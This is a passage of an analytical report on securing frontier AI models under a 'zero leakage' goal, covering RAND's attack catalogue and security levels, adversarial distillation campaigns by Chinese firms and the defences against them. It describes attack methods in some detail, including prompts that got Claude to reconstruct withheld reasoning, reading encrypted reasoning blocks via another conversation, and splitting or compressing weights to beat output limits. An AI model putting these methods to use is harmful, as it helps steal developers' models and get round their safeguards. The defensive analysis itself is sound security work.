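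On November 24, a judge agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion saying prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence had wrongly assumed the investigation was complete. The case is therefore better evidence that offices are an exposed part of the attack surface than that a foreign state was exploiting them.

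The case also helps test what counts as a leak. Alfozan was allowed in the building but not allowed to hear those meetings. If he planted the recorder and listened to the recordings, the leak occurred when he heard the protected information, even if he never passed it on. If he planted it but nobody ever heard the recordings, it was only an attempted leak.

#### Partners and the public

A developer that gives partner organisations access to a model adds their staff, computers and suppliers to its attack surface. Government reviewers who test models before release add entry points in the same way.

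Restricting a release to partners does not guarantee that only partners will use the model. Anthropic limited the release of Mythos to control who could use it, but forum members got in on the day the company announced the release.

A developer that approves only a few partners may still be giving access to many users. Suppose a developer approves 50 companies and each gives access to 40 employees. An outsider might then borrow or steal the account of any of 2,000 people, and the developer may have checked only the 50 companies. If one user in 1,000 shares a login in a given month, the developer should expect about two unauthorised users a month, even if every company is trustworthy.

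The public service is the only layer that a developer deliberately opens to strangers. A customer may try to make the model reveal something about how it works, or collect enough answers to train another model. Limits on each account help, but a determined customer can spread the requests over many proxy accounts. Such an attacker may not need to break into anything, since every request goes through the public service and looks much like other customers' requests.

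### RAND's catalogue of attack vectors

RAND lists 38 attack vectors against model weights in nine categories. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later adapted the list to algorithmic insights and identified 44 vectors in the same categories.

| Category | General idea | Vectors for weights | Vectors for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws | 4 | 3 |
| Compromising credentials | Obtaining or misusing a real user's access | 4 | 3 |
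| Undermining access control | Breaking the system that decides who may enter | 4 | 2 |
| Bypassing access control | Finding a badly configured system or a less protected copy | 3 | 2 |
| AI-specific vectors | Exploiting AI software or a model's answers | 5 | 5 |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | Eavesdropping, surveillance and reaching isolated networks | 3 | 9 |
| Physical access | Entering sites or getting hold of devices | 7 | 9 |
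| Supply chain | Going through suppliers of code, equipment or services | 3 | 4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribing, pressuring or planting staff | 5 | 7 |

The top four categories, which are mostly conventional hacking, account for 15 of the vectors against weights but only 10 of those against insights. The bottom four, which involve surveillance, buildings, suppliers and people, account for 18 against weights and 29 against insights. The exact counts are not very meaningful, because they depend partly on whether the researchers listed two similar attacks as one entry or two. But the direction of the difference makes sense, because a hidden microphone is useless for copying terabytes of weights but may be all a thief needs to learn a training method.

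RAND also divides attackers into five classes according to the resources behind an operation. Its five security levels correspond to them one for one.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hacker | One person with some expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
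| 3 | Criminal syndicate, industrial spy or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-sponsored group or intelligence agency | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in class 3 with crime syndicates because robust protection against either takes a similar level of investment, even though some of the measures differ. Most insiders have far fewer than ten colleagues and far less than $1 million, but they start with access that an outside group would have to gain.

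RAND's experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker. They judged eight of the 38 to be feasible for states but probably out of reach for the three lower classes. In its summary, RAND puts the number beyond nonstate attackers higher, at about a dozen. On either figure, attackers without state backing could plausibly use most of the list. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts rated several vectors as feasible for every class, even amateurs, including exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These work mainly because the defender has been careless, so an attacker needs little skill.

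The scores are for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary security, but an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Assuming independence overstates the attacker's chances, since a developer that detects one attempt may prevent the next. But RAND thinks the leading cyber powers can each mount class 4 operations more than 100 times a year, so a defence that stops most attempts may not be enough.

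The catalogue is strong evidence that these routes exist. RAND interviewed 32 experts and found real-world uses of the vast majority of the vectors, though mostly against organisations other than AI developers. The catalogue is weaker evidence of how likely each attack is, because the scores are pooled opinions and the experts disagreed much more about what states can do than about what amateurs and criminals can do. RAND suspects that its assessment is too low, because the most advanced intrusions usually go undiscovered for years and victims seldom disclose them.

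A developer cannot make up for neglecting one category of attack by protecting itself strongly against another, and attackers usually combine several. For example, someone might use a stolen password to get into an office network, where a badly configured server holds a forgotten copy of the model weights.

### When a smaller surface is not safer

Reducing the number of entry points can mean that a breach at any one of them exposes more secrets. Suppose that a developer divides its secret methods among ten teams with separate files, and that each team has a 5% chance of suffering a theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 40%, but each successful thief gets only a tenth of the secrets. If the developer instead keeps everything in one well-guarded system with a 2% chance of theft, a leak of any size is 20 times less likely, but the chance of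 losing everything in one year rises from almost zero to 2%. A strict zero-leakage policy favours the single system, because the aim is to prevent any leak, whatever its size. A government that cares most about avoiding a total loss might reasonably prefer the ten teams.

This objection has less force for weights, since every copy is complete. Ten copies give thieves ten chances to steal the whole model, so RAND is right to recommend keeping all copies on a few closely monitored systems. It also recommends several layers of defence, so that a single failure doesn't expose the weights. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues centre their approach on compartmentalisation. They want insights to be stored in fewer places, but they also want fewer people to know everything. That avoids some of the danger of concentration, although whoever manages access to all the compartments becomes an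 unusually valuable target.

Another weakness is that the size of an attack surface doesn't reflect how determined the attackers are. Manadhata and colleagues deliberately made no assumptions about attackers' skills or resources. In the invented example, the maintenance login had an effort score of 5. For an intelligence agency that already has the right tools, the effort might be 1, which would raise the login's contribution from 2 to 10. Closing the two entry points would then have cut the methods total by about half, from 23 to 12, instead of by about three-quarters, from 15 to 4.

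Low effort scores are realistic for such attackers because, as RAND notes, states reuse their tools, so one more operation can cost far less than building the capability. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." This makes reducing the surface more important, because the developer cannot count on the remaining entry points being too difficult to use. A score calculated with criminals in mind may also be badly wrong for a state.

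Finally, the product itself is part of the attack surface. The company in the example could close its forgotten test command without losing anything, but it could not stop answering customers' requests without shutting down the service. It can reduce the damage that an answer allows, for instance by refusing certain requests, or make misuse harder by checking who its customers are. But some honest customers will then get refusals, and others will go to a competitor with fewer checks. The same problem arises inside the company, where researchers need to talk to one another to develop methods, even though those conversations might leak them.

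## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also use the answers that a developer sells to train its own model through distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes this authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which copies another company's model without permission. The forum is an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023.

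### How a copier trains the student

A typical campaign has six steps:

1. The copier gets access to the teacher through the developer's API, a cloud company or a reseller.
2. It prepares questions about the skills it wants, such as repairing code.
3. It sends the questions to the teacher and records the answers.
4. It throws out the wrong or useless answers.
5. It trains the student to reproduce the rest.
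6. It may then improve the student by reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned good marks.

In the fifth step, the student receives a question and the beginning of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training raises the probability of the tokens the teacher wrote by lowering the sum of −ln(p) over all the tokens in the recorded answers, where p is the probability the student assigned to the teacher's token. A token assigned a 10% probability adds about 2.3 to the sum, and one assigned 50% adds about 0.7. The copier never needs the teacher's weights, and the two models can differ in size and design.

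Copiers particularly want the teacher's reasoning, the working that many models write out before they answer, because it shows the student how to reach the answer. Leading developers therefore hide the full reasoning or show customers a summary. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one way round this, in which DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so the teacher can supply marks for the sixth step as well as answers for the fifth.

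### What the student learns

Distillation can transfer chosen skills, but not reliably. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that student models improved in most of the settings it tested but got worse in some. On the logic puzzles where distillation worked poorly, a stronger teacher did not consistently help.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of how much the hidden reasoning adds. OpenAI trained copies of one student model on a teacher model's coding and defensive security work. Some copies saw only what customers normally see, namely the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools. Others also saw the exact reasoning, and they generally did better after the first round of training. After further training, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar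 el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, they did better only when the students could use the most computing OpenAI tried, and did worse with less.

Outside research also suggests that hiding the reasoning gives limited protection. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs improved a student model's reasoning as much as attacks that extracted the full hidden text. Some defences that looked effective just after distillation failed once the copier added reinforcement learning.

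Safety training transfers less reliably than skill. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) examined students trained only on a medical model's safe answers, which contain no refusals to imitate. But a teacher's attitude toward harm can carry over. In *Imprinting* (2026), students became more accepting of harm if their teacher accepted it and less accepting if their teacher avoided it.

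These results are compatible because a student model can learn only from the recorded answers. A copier who asks only about software will collect few refusals. The filters and account bans around the original model do not transfer at all, although the copier could build its own.

### How copying differs from stealing the weights

Copying a model through its answers doesn't require a break-in, but it captures only some of the skills the copier asks about, and the copier still needs chips to train the student model. Stealing the weights yields the whole model, including abilities that nobody thought to ask about. The copier's requests can look ordinary, as in Anthropic's example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations arrive tens of thousands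 of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

A developer can secure a model's weights, but it has to show customers the model's answers if it wants to sell them. It can still keep a model from copiers by not releasing it. Copiers move quickly once a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model during a copying campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

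A campaign against OpenAI in July 2026 came closer to a break-in, because the operators were after model reasoning that OpenAI deliberately withholds from its customers. OpenAI encrypts this reasoning and gives it to the customer's software as a block, which the software sends back with the next request. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the operators took a block from one conversation and asked a model in another conversation to write out the block's contents. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they did not break the encryption or compromise a database.

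### The accusations and the replies

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, on April 23, 2026. He accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). He wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection (quoted in ASIS, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). He said they also used jailbreaks, tricks that make a model ignore its rules. The memorandum also committed the administration to sharing information and coordinating defences (Just Security, *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*).

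The developers have published more detailed figures. The last column below divides requests by accounts.

| Developer and period | Alleged copiers | Accounts | Requests | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 |
| Anthropic, ten days, reported September 2026 | Moonshot AI | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 |
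| OpenAI, July 2026 | People linked to Moonshot AI, perhaps with others | Over 4,000 | 16,000 | About 4 |

MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges and DeepSeek for just over 150,000. Lawfare adds that Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models. OpenAI has acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.

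In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three that Anthropic had accused. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's reported $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the true cost of the copied data.

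Some of the agencies' details are inconsistent. They list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025. By then, R1, one of the two DeepSeek models the agencies say the data was used for, had been out for months. Later versions of DeepSeek's models might explain part of the mismatch.

Outsiders also have to take much of the attribution on trust. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attribution, based on internet addresses, account data and reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. OpenAI offered no hard evidence for linking the July campaign to Moonshot, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

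Moonshot denied in July that it had used distillation to create its Kimi K3 model, Tom's Hardware reported. Beijing has called the accusations "baseless", according to AI CERTs. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report, describes private meetings in Chengdu in July at which Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the memorandum as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially with open-source models.

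Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation from American models had spread from research into mainstream industry. The review is good evidence that the practice is common in China, but not that most of it is covert.

How much the copiers gain is less certain. Kratsios conceded that the copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, however, reports that the Chinese model GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Anthropic's Opus 4.6, outperformed it on one group's hacking tests. If the allegation is true, a copy can beat the original at a dangerous skill, though some of that copy's ability probably came from sources other than the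 original.

Overall, there is strong evidence that somebody covertly collected answers on a large scale. The evidence about who did it is reasonable but mostly unpublished. Nobody has shown how much worse the Chinese models would be without the copied data.

### What the defences cost

Anthropic tightened its identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which copiers had exploited most often, so honest students and small companies also face more scrutiny. In September 2025 it barred companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based. It expected to lose revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars" as a result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. Copiers get round such checks by buying access from resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed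 copying with unrelated customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

**Limits on use.** A cap on requests per account would hardly have slowed the July campaign against OpenAI, in which accounts averaged about four requests each, fewer than many honest customers send in an hour. Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts and bills for some blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive. It has turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

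Anthropic says its filter's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a service with 100 million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that an innocent customer may find it hard to accept being billed for a blocked request.

**Hiding the reasoning.** OpenAI reported that automated attacks recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99%. These are large improvements, though each company measured its own. The remaining data could still be useful, since a 99% cut to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would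 leave 160,000, slightly more than it attributed to DeepSeek.

Hiding a model's reasoning also has a downside for customers, who pay for those tokens. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, argued that people who run AI agents need the reasoning to notice when an agent is going wrong, ideally before it does something destructive.

**Altering the answers.** The security agencies advised developers to subtly change their responses to suspected copiers, so that the answers teach a student model less. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) models this as a contest between developer and copier. The developer's best defence is to multiply the probability of giving each answer by e^(−λv) and rescale, where v is the answer's value for training a student. A larger λ gives stronger protection but moves the answers further from the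 original model's. The copier's best reply is to weight each answer it receives by e^(ηv), where a larger η means a stronger preference for useful answers. With η = 2, for example, an answer with a value of 1 gets about 88% of the weight when the only alternative has a value of 0.

On two sets of mathematics problems, this selective training raised students' accuracy by roughly 50% compared with training on all the answers equally. Defences that looked strong against a careless copier were much weaker against a careful one. On one problem set, the leading defence also took 2.9 times the teacher's normal running time, and a faster one by Allouah and colleagues took 1.6 times. Honest customers wrongly suspected of copying would receive worse answers and might never find out.

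Someone who copies models by spreading requests across several developers may look harmless to each one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google therefore share information about suspected copying through the Frontier Model Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. A likely drawback is that one company's mistake could cut a customer off from several services.

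**Sanctions.** The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 (H.R. 8283) would punish those who copy models despite technical defences. The secretary of state would assess which foreign entities are extracting abilities from closed American models, and the government would publish a list of them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses the bill. Those responsible could face blocking sanctions, which freeze their assets and forbid Americans to deal with them, or be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

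Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the bill on April 15, 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *H.R. 8283*. Neither chamber is known to have passed it, and it will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that carrying it out would cost about $35 million up to 2031. Proof is a greater difficulty than funding, because the government would have to identify the company behind a network of false accounts before it could fairly punish anyone.

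### Whether copying is theft

There are good reasons not to call distillation "theft". It is common, and Reuters described it as not illegal. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that prominent early research on reasoning models built on Gemini. Anthropic and the security agencies accept that the technique is legitimate in itself. The developer keeps its model, and a copier that pays for the answers has bought them. If the copier later uses them in a way the contract forbids, that is wrong, but it is not normally theft.

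Loose use of the word can also mislead people about what happened. The Washington Examiner wrote that foreign entities were "cracking into" American networks, but the passage ASIS quoted from the memorandum describes proxy accounts and jailbreaks.

But some copiers go beyond breach of contract by using false identities, which is deception whatever they do with the answers. The word "theft" fits best when a copier extracts hidden reasoning, because the developer kept it secret and never offered it for sale. The weakest case for the word is a customer who openly buys answers and trains a small model on them.

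An unauthorised transfer counts as a leak under the zero leakage goal whether or not it is theft, but the distinction matters more for sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions will be "on the table" when distillation becomes theft of intellectual property. Chinese officials said in Chengdu that they were open to acting in the same circumstances, so the two governments disagree more about which cases count as theft than about the principle of acting against it.

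### Whether a public model can reach zero

A publicly sold model cannot meet a zero-leakage standard that covers its abilities. An answer that shows a programmer how to repair code can also be used to train another model to do the same. In Allouah and colleagues' model, a developer can keep increasing the parameter λ to make its answers less useful for training, but this also moves them further from the answers its customers are paying for. Javaheri and colleagues think that defences which examine requests in batches might work better than existing ones. Such defences could catch more copiers, but a patient copier could still send fewer requests or buy recorded answers from honest customers.

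A government could nominally reach zero leakage by treating every answer sold as authorised, whatever the buyer does with it. The policy would then protect only what the developer withholds, such as the weights and the hidden reasoning. That standard is possible to meet, although even an attack that succeeds 0.2% of the time would breach it. It would also exclude most of the copying that Kratsios complained about.

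Developers can more realistically aim to make copying a model's abilities slow and expensive than to prevent it entirely. If a copier needs six months instead of one to collect enough answers, its student model will imitate a model that the developer may already have replaced. A developer that insists on zero leakage has to keep the model off the market, and must still trust every partner that receives the model's answers.

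## What zero leakage would require

Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from using its answers to copy it, but the developer still has to guard the weights and the methods used to produce them. RAND (2024) says its report on securing weights gave the first public recommendations for stopping the most capable states. The report grades protection on five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which have become a widely accepted measure.

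### The five security levels

To reach a level, a developer adds new measures to everything that the lower levels require.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and professionals who attack at random | Logins with a second factor, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals and groups making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
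| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes the weights hard for staff to copy, approval by several people, sweeps for hidden devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

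Zero leakage is a stricter standard than any of RAND's security levels. RAND defines the first four by the attacks that a system "can likely thwart". It is more cautious about SL5, the highest, which it describes as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each layer and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is 1 in 100 with two layers, 1 in 10,000 with four and 1 in 100 million with eight. Real layers are rarely that independent, because the same administrators may run several of them. An employee whose job already takes them past five of the eight layers has only three left to defeat, which raises the chance to 1 in 1,000.

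### The main measures of the top level

At SL5, the developer stores the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND exempts models in production use, which need some link to customers. For that link, it recommends developing something like the hardware security modules that banks use, tamper-resistant devices that can use a secret key without revealing it.

A developer should also keep few copies of the weights and give few people access to them. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how few people. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number with access falls to perhaps the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Having staff reach the weights only through software that resists copying would ease the dispute.

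The experts overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted while the model runs. An ordinary computer has to decrypt a file in memory to use it, so anyone who controls the machine can read it there. With confidential computing, the processor decrypts the data only inside a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The weights' owner releases the key only after the chip provides a cryptographic signature proving which software it is running. This would protect weights from a cloud company's staff, for example, although the owner still has to trust the chip's manufacturer. In mid-2024 RAND considered the technology promising but not ready for production.

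Limits on outgoing data make a large file slow to steal. RAND wants hardware to enforce these limits at SL4 and above, because an attacker who has taken over a machine's software could switch off a limit that exists only in software.

The people around the weights need checking too. SL4 includes occasional integrity tests for employees and vetting of investors and others with influence over the company. SL5 adds supervision of everyone with physical access to the weights, and personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material.

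Some of these rules would make daily work harder. SL5 forbids any backup method of recovering a lost encryption key, so a mistake could lock a developer out of its own model. If a fault stopped the service, engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network to find the cause.

### Whether a developer could build it

In 2024 RAND listed seven measures that it thought developers could put in place within a year, such as reducing the number of people with access and hiring outsiders to attempt break-ins. None was widespread at the time. RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible. It thought that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies.

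RAND's experts disagreed about what the top two security levels would require. At one extreme, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. At the other, some said no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, even a perfect implementation of SL5 would leave such a state with a good chance of success.

In 2025, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, proposed a national sprint towards SL5. The White House would coordinate two to three years of work on software, hardware, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. Government researchers would develop ways to find and replace insecure code, for instance, and the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would stage realistic attacks on important AI systems every quarter. The buildings would cost the most. Nevo wants a feasibility study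 first, then small pilot sites that run trained models, and finally full-scale, government-owned secure data centres costing tens of billions of dollars.

Nevo presents the sprint as a way for the country to develop the tools now and decide later whether any model needs them, so the sprint itself would not slow AI progress. The tools would be less useful if that decision came late. A model found to be dangerous after training could be moved to a pilot site, but a spy might already have copied it from an ordinary data centre.

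By August 2026, part of the 2024 conclusion was out of date. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that engineers could build with proven technology to run trained models. It divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information pass in only one direction. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and very little physical access, so RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. Such facilities would not protect a model during training, when researchers most need to change it. RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and prototypes, so the report is evidence that SL5 is possible for a narrow purpose, but not proof that a finished facility would work.

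### The level that developers have reached

In the sources discussed here, Anthropic has published more about its weight security than the other leading developers. It grades its protection on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers do not correspond to RAND's. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said its ASL-3 measures aim to stop most attackers without state backing, such as criminals and corporate spies. The measures include a second employee's approval for access to the weights, hourly login checks for the most powerful accounts and a rule that only approved software can run on staff devices.

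ASL-3's exclusions matter more for zero leakage. The standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's stated goal was lower than SL3 on at least that point.

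Anthropic again excluded states and sophisticated insiders in its next report, and added that no frontier developer, itself included, could yet stop them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that the rating came from two unnamed people and that Reuters could not verify it. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026)). Her statement and Anthropic's own admissions make the rating credible.

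In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools, but it did not give a security level. Nevo found in 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework did not commit it to any concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. These were written plans from 2025, and actual security may have been better.

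SL3 should be achievable. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 controls and estimates that an organisation could introduce them in six to 12 months. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, with protection against insiders, including the chief executive.

Developers also have to keep improving their security just to maintain their current level of protection. In its August report, Anthropic pointed out that new data centres enlarge the attack surface and that attackers' tools were improving faster than defences. It also pointed out that making a model harder to copy through its answers makes stealing the weights more attractive by comparison.

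### How risk grows with the number of organisations

A developer that reached SL5 could still lose control of a model through the organisations it shared the model with. Suppose each organisation independently has a 1% chance of a leak in a given year. The probability that none of n organisations has a leak that year is 0.99^n, so the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99^n.

Anthropic gave Mythos to roughly 50 partners in the programme's first month, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 39% a year. Anthropic later wanted to add about 70 more, which would have brought the total to about 120 and the chance to 70%.

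To hold the total risk to 1% a year with 120 organisations, each would need a yearly risk of about 0.008%, or one leak in 12,000 years. Each would have to be roughly 120 times safer than the organisations in the example. Even then, the chance of at least one leak over a decade would be almost 10%.

The 1% figure is invented, and nobody has good data for the real one. Treating leaks as independent is also a simplification. If all 120 organisations relied on the same login software, one flaw could expose many of them at once. Leaks would then tend to cluster in the same years, leaving more years without any for the same average risk.

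Unequal security among partners usually matters more. If 119 organisations met the 0.008% target and the last had a 5% risk, the total risk would be about 6%, most of it from that one partner. A developer can therefore gain more by finding its weakest partner than by making the other 119 slightly safer. For the same probability of a leak, the loss would be much worse if partners hold the weights than if they only send requests to the model.

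### Weights are slow to steal

Because weights files are large, limiting how fast data can leave a network can make stealing them much slower. At one gigabit per second, a thief can send out a one-terabyte file in about 2.2 hours. At one megabit per second, a thousandth of that speed, the same theft takes about 93 days, and someone watching the network is much more likely to notice it. Anthropic introduced such limits with its ASL-3 protections in 2025 and hoped eventually to make them so low that a thief would struggle to finish before the company noticed, even after breaking into much of its network.

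Thieves can shorten the wait in two ways. They can store each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, which makes the model somewhat worse but shrinks the file by three-quarters and cuts the 93 days to about 23. They can also split the file across machines. If the limit applies to each machine separately, a thief who controls 100 machines that hold the weights can send a different piece from each and get the whole terabyte out in about 22 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the secure area.

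A low output limit is difficult to set for a busy public service. If a service sends its customers a million tokens a second in total, at about four bytes each, its legitimate traffic is about 32 megabits a second. A thief who could disguise the weights as answers and use all of that capacity would need less than three days to steal a terabyte. In practice, the thief would have to go more slowly to hide among real answers. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and others both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. The limits suit a research cluster or a small secure facility much better than a popular chatbot. They also don't stop someone from walking out with a hard drive, which is why the top level restricts what people can carry.

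### Insights fit on a page

No limit on outgoing data can stop an algorithmic insight from leaking. A one-page description of about 3,000 characters takes roughly a fortieth of a second to send at one megabit a second, and an engineer could also leak the insight from memory, without using a network. In 2023, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to attacksurfaceai's *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

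Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the RAND scale into five insight security levels. The lowest two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds formal rules for classifying information, a programme to detect insider threats and separate network zones. A company could probably do all of this without fundamentally changing how it works. The top two levels would require major changes: researchers would work in isolated, shielded rooms after government-style vetting, share only what their own project required, and accept restrictions on their travel and communication.

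Protecting insights is therefore more disruptive than protecting weights to the same level, because it restricts conversations as well as files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a developer might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its insights. A government that wants zero leakage of both cannot make that compromise. Protecting insights also requires protecting weights, because a thief who has the weights can sometimes work out the methods that produced them.

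### Why nobody can verify zero

A developer may never learn of a leak, so how much it can conclude from a year with no detected leaks depends on how good its detection is. Suppose there was a 20% chance of a leak during the year and the developer would notice 90% of leaks. If it noticed nothing, the chance that a leak happened anyway is 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2.4%. If it would notice only 10% of leaks, which may be more realistic against a leading intelligence service, the chance is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%, barely below the original 20%. The chance would be zero only if the developer were certain to notice any leak.

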